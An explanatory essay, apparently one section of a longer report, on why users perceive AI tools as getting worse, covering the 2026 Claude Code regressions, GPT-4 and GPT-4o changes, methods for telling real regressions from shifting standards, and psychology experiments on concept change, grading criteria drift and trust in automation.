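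### Why Anthropic was slow to find the causes

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. A fault that affects few sessions barely changes the total. Suppose users complain about 2% of 10,000 daily sessions, which makes 200 complaints, and chance typically moves that number by about 14 either way. If a bug doubles the complaint rate in one session out of twenty, the expected number rises only to 210. (These figures are invented.)

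The three changes also reached different people at different times. Users who never left a session idle avoided the bug, and those who set the effort level themselves avoided the new default. The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and none of the three was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Together, the changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

Anthropic's employees did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because many of them were using a different build from the public one. The code with the caching bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the engineers looking for it, and they needed more than a week to confirm its cause.

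Other companies' tools have the same weakness. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. The project's automated checks missed every drop in quality that the researchers documented. The researchers also observe that users tend to blame the model for problems that begin in the harness.

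Anthropic initially responded to complaints by implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible for any problems, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. Yet Anthropic later said it was able to find the faults thanks to users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

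### How good the users' evidence was

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, who published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files on 2 April. She reported that the model had begun to reason less and to edit code before researching the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that her symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified. The dates match less well, because Laurenzo placed the start of the decline in February, before any of the three changes, and the caching bug was only a week old when she published.

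Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, offered two other explanations in a reply that he also posted on Hacker News. Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from the interface and saved transcripts, so anyone analyzing the transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. In February, the company had also started letting Opus 4.6 determine how long it reasoned. Cherny said the company had evaluated that change carefully, but Laurenzo may still have detected a real effect.

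Other evidence was much weaker. On 12 April the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen by 15 percentage points, and presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. As VentureBeat reported, the software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier test had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. The retest also came after Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and before it introduced the third.

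Estimates of the damage differed widely. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, head of the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic's 3% figure measures only the effect of the length limit on one evaluation, so the two don't contradict each other, but neither shows how much worse the tool was for a typical user. Rising standards may also have added to the complaints, but how much is unknown because nobody appears to have asked users to judge saved output from before the changes.

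### A broken design and a poor choice

The caching bug was a failure by every definition in the first section, because the software did something its designers had not intended. The lower effort setting worked as designed. Anthropic knew it would reduce quality somewhat but judged the shorter waits worth it, and Cherny described medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. Leveson would presumably not call the lower setting a failure, since the software met its requirement. Avižienis and colleagues could call it a fault in the specification.

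Anthropic later called the effort change "the wrong tradeoff" because users said they would rather have high effort by default and lower it for simple tasks. Most users had left the setting at medium, which might mean that they were satisfied or that they had not noticed the change. One person who replied to Cherny learned of the new default only after the tool's work got worse, and estimated that they had lost about a day.

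Cherny also wrote that Anthropic should ideally have chosen medium effort from the start. Users would then have had the same product in March without having seen Opus 4.6 do better in the same tool. Some would still have found it inadequate for difficult engineering, but others would probably have been content. The failure therefore depended partly on comparison with the February product. The second group could be disappointed by the change without having raised their standards after it.

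The length limit falls between the other two. The instruction shortened the output, as Anthropic intended, but the company had not meant to give up any coding quality. Because the intended behaviour itself caused the problem, Anthropic could not fix it by restoring that behaviour, as it would with a bug. Only a test of coding quality could reveal the problem.

### Earlier complaints about AI getting worse

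Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer. Its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), acknowledges that several Claude models gave degraded answers between 5 August and 5 September. The faults were in the infrastructure that ran the models. InfoQ (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler bug. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Internal checks missed the problems until many users had complained, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and Anthropic promised more sensitive tests. Seven months later, its tests again missed faults, this time in a different layer of the product.

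The best-known earlier evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same prompts. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 99.7% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on the share that were composite, which in this test was half.

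The coding results depend heavily on the standard used to judge them. The researchers asked for "the code only" and sent each answer straight to an automatic judge. In March, 52% of GPT-4's programs ran and passed, but in June only 10% did, largely because the model had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June figure was 70%. GPT-4 had become better at programming, although it was worse at following the instruction to return only code. A company that fed the answers directly into other software would have seen a serious regression, while a person copying code from a chat window would have seen an improvement.

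In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the option to use the older model. The company regarded this as an upgrade, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* describes complaints about GPT-5's writing and grief from people who had considered GPT-4o a friend. Other users, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), had spent a long time learning the old model's quirks and building their work around them, and they found its replacement less creative and less reliable. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in posts quoted by Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

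Both sides could be right about GPT-5, because a model can improve at mathematics and get worse at the kind of fiction criticism one person used it for. These users were judging the new model by qualities that OpenAI had given less weight, so they had not necessarily raised their standard. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

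### Telling a regression from a risen standard

A company that receives more complaints can investigate them in four steps if it has kept the old version of the product and some of its answers.

1. Run the same saved prompts on the old and new versions, several times each.
2. Have the same people judge all the answers in the same week, without knowing which version wrote them. Ask which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.
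3. As a frozen reference, mix in old answers that people already judged when they were new.
4. Sort the complaints by product version and divide them by the number of sessions on each.

The repeated runs in the first step show how much a version's answers vary by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on the same opinion survey. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, far more than chance would explain.

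Suppose people accepted 80% of the old version's answers in January. In April, judges accept 74% of those same saved answers and 65% of the new version's. (These numbers are also invented.) The total fall then has two parts:

80 − 65 = (80 − 74) + (74 − 65)

Six points come from the change in the judges' standard, because the saved answers did not change. The other nine come from the product's decline, measured by April's standard. Under January's standard, the same decline could reduce acceptances by more or less than nine points, as in the threshold model.

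The six points are meaningful only if the judges are comparable. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines human ratings of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the agent's raw scores levelled off, hiding an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations over five months. The researchers could correct for this because the first reviewer had scored every batch. A company should keep some of its January judges on the April panel so that it can make the same correction.

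| New version against old, judged blind | Saved answers, judged again | Complaints per session | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Accepted as often as before | Higher on the new version | Regression |
| No different | Accepted less often | Higher on every version | Higher standard or closer reading |
| Worse | Accepted less often | Higher on every version, most on the new one | Both |
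| Better for some tasks, worse for others | Accepted as often as before | Higher among certain users | A trade-off that suits some users badly |
| No different | Accepted as often as before | Higher on the new version | A fault that the saved prompts miss |
| No different | Accepted as often as before | Higher on every version | Harder tasks, a fault common to all versions, or more willingness to complain |

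The caching bug could easily have produced the fifth pattern, because only a saved session that included an hour's break would have triggered it. The tests also have to use the public product with its default settings. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to monitor a model through its API by checking hourly whether its probabilities for the next word have shifted. The method flagged 37 suspected changes across seven providers, but it would have missed all three changes to Claude Code because they didn't affect the API.

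In cases like GPT-4o's, blind judging can show whether people prefer the old model's answers, but not how much they miss a familiar companion or mind losing the work they put into learning its habits.

Complaint counts can also mislead. People who install updates first may be more demanding, so a company should ideally give the new version to a random group of users before everyone else. News coverage can also encourage people to report problems they would once have ignored. Zhang and Esposito allowed for such influences by comparing complaints about the interviews with complaints about other technical issues. The interview complaints fell by about 10% a month relative to the others, which supports the reviewers' finding that the agent had improved. The comparison would still mislead if users became more willing to complain about the interviews but not about other issues.

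## Experiments on people whose criteria shift while they judge

A company that asks people to judge saved answers again can learn that their standard has moved, but not why. Experiments suggest two causes that can take effect within a single session. People widen or narrow a category depending on how often they see clear examples of it, and people who grade AI outputs work out what they want as they grade.

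### When blue dots become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues reported seven experiments on Harvard students in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In the first, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and labelled each dot "blue" or "not blue". For one group, about half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% from the 351st dot onwards. The first group labelled the in-between shades the same way at the end as at the start, while the second group by the end called some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue.

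The effect was hard to remove. It appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped abruptly instead of gradually. In an experiment with 91 students, the researchers asked some to answer consistently and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. The estimated shift, relative to students who saw a steady mix, was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus seems to have reduced the shift a little, but the instruction alone did not. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed their idea of blue.

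The same thing happened with more complex categories. As threatening faces became rare, 48 students began to see milder faces as threatening. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and they then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction.

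The ethics experiment is the closest of the seven to grading AI outputs, because participants read text and made a value judgement. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with 138 students, who decided whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described mental illness. The students' concept of mental illness expanded only slightly as clear cases became rare. The researchers calculated that a study of this size would detect such a small effect only about two times in three, so the result needs replication.

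One explanation is range–frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its position between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among the other items. If 50 of the last 100 dots were blue, an in-between shade ranks about 51st for blueness. If only six were blue, the same shade ranks about seventh and looks bluer. Albrecht and Spektor discuss the theory in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) and cite a later study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the remaining examples of the rare category covered a wider range. When they tested a simple neural network for the same effect, it showed the opposite.

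### The decision criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose a reviewer flags AI transcripts that contain a serious failure. Let H be the share of failures that the reviewer flags, and F the share of acceptable transcripts that the reviewer flags by mistake. Then

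d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity. The second, c, is the decision criterion. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards flagging (a "liberal" criterion), and a positive c means that the reviewer leans against it (a "conservative" one).

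A reviewer who flags 80% of failures and 20% of acceptable transcripts has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If the reviewer later flags 90% of failures and 34% of acceptable transcripts, d′ is almost unchanged at 1.69, but c has fallen to −0.43. The reviewer catches more failures only because they flag more transcripts of both kinds. A reviewer who had learned to read more closely might instead flag 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable transcripts, which would raise d′ to 2.56 and leave c at 0. Calculating d′ and c therefore makes it possible to distinguish stricter judges from more perceptive ones, which was not possible with the votes on Chatbot Arena.

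Signal detection analysis requires a correct answer for each item. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. The same is true of many AI outputs. Reviewers can agree that a chatbot invented a court case, but they may never agree on whether its advice was too vague.

### How feedback reverses the shift

Levari's result surprised researchers who study rare targets, because they had usually found the opposite. People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, for example, miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the difference. Levari's students never learned whether their answers were right, while people in many of the search experiments did.

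To test this, Lyu and colleagues had people sort 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In each set, the blue share fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. The researchers treated the midpoint of the colour range as the true boundary to calculate d′ and c. Among the 51 people in the analysis, the criterion became more liberal without feedback and more conservative with it, while d′ hardly changed. With feedback, people even rejected some clearly blue dots.

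The proposed explanation is that people monitor whatever information they have. Without feedback, they may notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. With feedback, they learn that blue dots are rare and that many of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say "blue" less. The effect of feedback can persist after it ends. In a second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, those who began with feedback did not expand the category when the feedback stopped.

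*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no consistent change in sensitivity. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with no feedback. The average may be too high, because effects tended to be larger in smaller studies and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Still, they expect a shift in the same direction in nearly all future search studies.

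Removing feedback does not always make people expand a category. Caruso and colleagues describe several applied search tasks, including spotting road hazards, in which people without feedback avoided the usual conservative shift but did not clearly move the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports the same result for novices and medical professionals looking for abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more conservative as the cells became rarer, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion moved significantly.

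In their review of earlier work, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude that expansion is most reliable when people get no feedback, do not know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for recognising it. All three conditions often hold for people who grade chatbot answers for tone or helpfulness. The conditions are less likely to hold for people who check whether a program runs, because those people can find out immediately whether they were right.

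### Counting failures in AI transcripts

These results come from experiments on dots, faces, images and short texts, so applying them to people who review AI is an inference. An invented example shows why they could matter for AI review. Reviewers read 1,000 AI transcripts a week, of which 50 contain serious failures and 100 are borderline. They flag all the serious failures and 10% of the borderline transcripts, making 60 reports. The developer then improves the system, and the number of transcripts with serious failures falls to five a week while the number of borderline ones stays at 100.

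| | Serious failures flagged | Borderline transcripts flagged | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 50 of 50 | 10 of 100 | 60 |
| After, same criterion | 5 of 5 | 10 of 100 | 15 |
| After, category expanded | 5 of 5 | 50 of 100 | 55 |
| After, category narrowed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 100 | 5 |

If the reviewers broaden their idea of a failure until they flag half of the borderline transcripts, reports fall only from 60 to 55, even though serious failures have fallen by 90%. A manager who sees only the total might conclude that the improvement barely worked. The share of reports that describe serious failures would also drop from 83% to 9%, so engineers could spend most of their time on minor problems.

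The last row shows what might happen if reviewers learned that failures had become rare and began to expect none. Reports would fall by 92%, but the reviewers would miss two of the five serious failures that remain. The total number of reports can therefore make a system look worse or better than it is, depending on what the reviewers know about their own accuracy.

Flagging more borderline cases can be reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not start to see tumours in healthy tissue because tumours are scarce. A company that has fixed its chatbot's dangerous answers might reasonably turn to its vague ones. But it should make that change openly and count the vague answers separately, so that a change in its reviewers' habits isn't mistaken for a lack of progress.

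A company can check for a shift by mixing known cases into the reviewers' work. Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest this for radiologists, who could get immediate feedback on scans whose correct diagnosis is already known. The extra cases take time to read, and the researchers say the effect of such occasional feedback is unknown. A company reviewing AI transcripts could mix in known serious failures to measure how many the reviewers miss. Borderline transcripts have no correct answer, but the company can save a fixed set and compare how reviewers judge it over time. Reviewers should get no feedback on that set, since feedback could change their criterion.

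### Criteria that people write while grading

In these experiments the researchers chose the category and people only had to apply it. A team that builds an application on a language model also has to decide what counts as a good output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people with experience building such applications try to do this. They included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants.

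The practitioners evaluated an application that processed 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model GPT-3.5 had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, and describe each in a sentence. It was not supposed to extract hashtags. The practitioners worked with EvalGen, a tool that uses a language model to suggest criteria and turn them into automatic checks. Some checks are short programs, which suit criteria such as length, and others are prompts that ask a language model to grade the output. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those marks.

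The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to work out what they wanted. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output. Practitioners also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two started by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, such as a name. After seeing many outputs break this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another practitioner noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and was unsure whether this broke the rule against hashtags, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

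The practitioners revised their rules deliberately, whereas the students in Levari's dot experiments shifted their criteria even when they were trying to be consistent. Criteria drift does not always raise standards, since the proper-noun rule became looser. A team whose criteria loosen could find fewer failures in the same outputs.

Drift in the criteria makes the grades less reliable. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Several sounded unsure of their criteria while grading, and Shankar and colleagues consider this the main reason some had little confidence in the final checks. The nine practitioners gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the checks matched their grades.

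Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing if the practitioners had had more than 40 minutes, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. The study was too small and short to settle the question. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) later studied 15 practitioners who used a similar tool to refine criteria for an AI grader. The practitioners made criteria more specific or more general, but they also changed their own judgements. Agreement between a person and an automatic grader may therefore improve because the person's judgements have changed.

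### Real drift or a response to the examples

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the criteria people wrote before seeing any outputs from those they added or refined afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received nutrition advice or tutoring. Each worked on three tasks from their field, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a student a hint about an equation. They typically spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone and another 15 revising them while reading three AI answers.

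Some of the new criteria corrected serious problems. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule against both. Others just described something the person had liked. One answer began by explaining that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then required answers to state right away whether a product was ideal. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether answers were understandable before seeing any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. The criteria of experts and lay users also became more alike once they had all read the answers.

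Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to the particular outputs. They compare the latter to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits the quirks of its training data and does badly on new data. The rule against unsafe diets would be just as useful for evaluating next year's model, but the rule about the opening of an answer might only describe one good answer that a dietitian happened to read.

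The study cannot separate the two explanations, because everyone who worked on a task saw the same three outputs. A follow-up could show different groups outputs from different models. Criteria that every group added would probably reflect the task, while criteria that only one group added would probably reflect the outputs it saw. Another group should get an extra 15 minutes without any outputs, since people may think of more criteria just because they have more time.

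### Acceptance criteria for applications built on language models

An acceptance criterion is a condition that a system must meet before it is released or approved. Customers and developers normally agree on these criteria before testing begins, partly so that nobody can adjust the test to suit the product. Agreeing in advance is difficult if people discover some of their requirements only by reading the system's outputs.

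The problem is older than language models. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, recall that Winston Royce criticised conventional software development in 1970 because people only analysed the requirements until testing, when they first experienced them. Some requirements depend on tacit knowledge, which people struggle to put into words or do not realise they have. Breaux and Singhal expect evaluation to take more of engineers' effort as AI agents make code cheaper to produce.

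Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then return to look for errors and omissions if the budget allows. They compare this to teachers who write a marking scheme before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues also use teachers as an example, but emphasise that teachers often revise the scheme as they discover common mistakes. A team can do both if it records its changes and uses different outputs to write the criteria and to test the system.

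**Versioned rubrics and regrading.** A versioned rubric is a written set of grading criteria in which every change gets a number, a date and a reason. Graders record the version they used with each grade. Suppose the doctor's office from the first section starts using AI to summarise voicemails. Version 1 of its rubric requires each summary to give the reason for the call and name any medicines. While grading, the nurse notices that when parents call about their children, the summaries often don't say who the patient is. Version 2 also requires each summary to identify the patient. The vendor then releases a new model, and the office grades 100 summaries from the old model and 100 from the new one (the numbers are invented).

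| | Pass under version 1 | Pass under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 90 | 70 |
| New release | 96 | 84 |

If the office compared the old release's original score with the new release's latest one, it would see a drop from 90 to 84 and might complain to the vendor. Regrading the old summaries under version 2 shows that the new release scores 14 points higher. Shankar and colleagues suggest that regrading after criteria change could make grades more accurate and consistent, though they did not test this.

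The office should also shuffle the old and new summaries together and hide which release produced each one. The dot experiments suggest that, after grading a batch with many bad summaries, the nurse might judge borderline summaries more harshly in a batch with few, even with the same written rubric.

A **held-out sample** is a set of outputs that nobody reads while writing the rubric. It serves the same purpose as the data that machine-learning researchers set aside to test a model after training.

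1. Experts write the first version of the rubric from the task alone.
2. Graders apply it to a development sample and revise it until further outputs prompt few changes.
3. The team freezes the rubric and decides what score is good enough for release.
4. Graders apply the frozen rubric to the held-out sample.
5. If they discover a missing criterion, the team adds it to the next version and collects a new held-out sample.

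EvalAssist supports part of this process by letting users refine their criteria on a subset of the data before applying them to the full dataset. For a held-out test, they would also have to exclude that subset from the final score. People should grade some of the remaining outputs themselves, because an automatic grader that matches their judgements on the subset may not match them on the rest.

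Freezing the rubric should not force a team to release a system it has found to be dangerous. If the held-out summaries show that the software sometimes reverses what a record says about a patient's allergy, the office should reject the release even though no criterion mentions allergies. Loosening a criterion requires more caution, because the team may be excusing whatever the system does. Requiring most entities to be proper nouns might have better described what EvalGen's users needed, or it might just have been easier for GPT-3.5 to satisfy. A new sample cannot settle which, so someone who knows how people will use the outputs has to decide.

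Held-out samples also often miss rare failures. If five outputs in 1,000 contain a serious failure, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none. The team would need about 600 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can supplement the sample with inputs designed to provoke the failure, such as voicemails in which one word reverses the meaning. The failure rate on those inputs would show whether the new release handles them better than the old one, but not how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

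## Experiments on trust: what users expect of automation and how much they check it

The people in those experiments looked at every item because judging it was their task, but people who use AI at work can choose what to check. The nurse in the first section stopped playing the recordings once the transcripts were nearly always right, so the next error reached the doctor unnoticed. Psychologists studied choices like this long before chatbots existed, mostly with autopilots, alarms and forecasting software. Their experiments support both effects of high expectations, though unevenly. People often turn against a machine more than its record warrants after seeing it make a mistake. They also often stop checking for errors when they haven't seen any.

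### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach a goal, even though the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that usually, but not always, follows trust. A nurse who distrusts transcription software may still accept its transcript without checking it against the recording because six patients are waiting.

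Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See use "resolution" to describe how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a vendor halves the error rate of its transcription software and a nurse trusts it only slightly more, resolution is poor. Trust can also be more or less specific to parts of the output. The nurse might rely on a transcript for a callback number but not for the name of a drug.

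In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of relying on automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

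Both terms assume a right amount of reliance, which changes as systems improve. Playing back every recording is sensible if one transcript in ten contains a serious error, but probably wasteful if one in 100,000 does. A nurse whose trust rises with the software's accuracy remains well calibrated. Problems arise if trust rises faster than accuracy, or if good transcripts of routine calls lead the nurse to trust the software just as much with calls about medicine.

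### The belief that automation is nearly perfect

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether it detected a soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err.

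Psychologists call the belief that machines almost never make mistakes the "perfect automation schema". People who hold it don't expect even occasional mistakes, so a single visible error can discredit the whole machine for them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) measured how unrealistic such beliefs can be. In one experiment, participants predicted how the 50 US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and they could use a statistical model's predictions instead of their own. The researchers asked them how many of the 50 ranks the model would get exactly right, and how many they would get right themselves.

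| Exact predictions out of 50 | Statistical model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen neither perform | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People who knew nothing about the model's record expected it to make five times as many exact predictions as it did. Those who had watched ten of its predictions still expected more than twice as many as it made. They also overestimated their own performance, by an even larger proportion. Some of what looks like a special faith in machines may therefore come from underestimating how hard the task is.

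### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to choose a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as a university admissions officer. They received eight facts about each of several real business school applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. Before the paid round, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A second group saw how accurate an algorithm's forecasts were, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentile points of the applicant's actual result earned them a dollar.

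People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. The result was the same when 354 others chose between the model and another person's forecasts, and in two online experiments on the airline task, with 410 and 1,036 people. In a fifth experiment, all 206 people saw both forecasters and were still reluctant to use the model under three different pay rules. The model did better in every experiment, with human forecasters making 15–29% more error on the applicants and 90–97% more on the airlines. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better.

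The loss of confidence was partly justified. People in the first experiment who had seen neither forecaster thought that 47% of the model's forecasts would land within five points. Those who had seen only the model perform put it at 28%. The bonuses the model would have earned imply a true figure of about 18%, so seeing the model's errors made people's estimates more accurate. Their mistake was to abandon the model for their own forecasts, only about 14% of which landed that close. Users who correctly conclude that an AI system is less accurate than they had thought may still make a mistake by no longer using it.

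The evidence is strong for these tasks, but the size of the effect varies. Dietvorst and colleagues got weaker results in some earlier studies, such as the airline one, and in the experiment with 410 people the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model win. The version with 1,036 people, which they ran as a check, confirmed the effect. Even in that version, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

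It is also unclear whether disappointment causes the aversion. In the experiment with 410 people, the researchers asked participants how the model had performed compared with their expectations, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The two groups that had seen it perform averaged 2.99 and 3.11, near the midpoint. They answered at the end, so they may have forgotten what they had expected, but a simple explanation based on disappointment would predict lower ratings.

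Other studies have found the opposite preference. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. This is compatible with Dietvorst's results, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model make mistakes also had more confidence in it than in the human.

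People reject good advice from other people as well as from machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both.

Users of language models may react less sharply than people in a forecasting experiment, because they see mistakes all the time. Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025), in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, surveyed 62 software engineers in companies and universities. Incorrect or unhelpful answers were the main source of frustration, but the engineers usually carried on with the task. One respondent knew that answers might be wrong and didn't care unless it happened often. Some who felt disappointed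 or guilty blamed their own poor prompts, while the angrier ones mostly blamed the model. Users therefore don't always say the AI has failed when it doesn't meet their expectations.

### Changing expectations of the same assistant

Dietvorst's experiments varied what people had seen, which changed their expectations. To measure the effect of expectations alone, researchers have to change them while keeping the system the same.

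Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted sentences requesting a meeting and offered to put the meeting in the user's calendar. In a pretest, people expected it to be about 75% accurate. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that most people would find it disappointing, then tested three ways of preparing them: a gauge stating that the assistant was 50% accurate, example sentences showing how it made decisions, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections.

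The gauge lowered people's expectations, but not to the true figure. Among 116 people, those who saw it rated the assistant's accuracy at 6.77, compared with 7.92 for those who did not, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 meant 50%. So people who had just read the true figure still expected nearly 70% accuracy. They may have discounted that figure because they had already tried a short demonstration.

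In a second study, 325 people used the assistant to handle 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant made ten errors, but one mostly highlighted sentences that were not meeting requests, while the other mostly missed real requests. People rated the version with more false highlights as more accurate (7.09 against 5.75) and more acceptable (5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale), contrary to what the researchers had expected. Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because a user can ignore a false highlight but has to schedule a missed meeting by hand. One system can therefore seem to fail more than another with the same error rate if its errors cause users more work.

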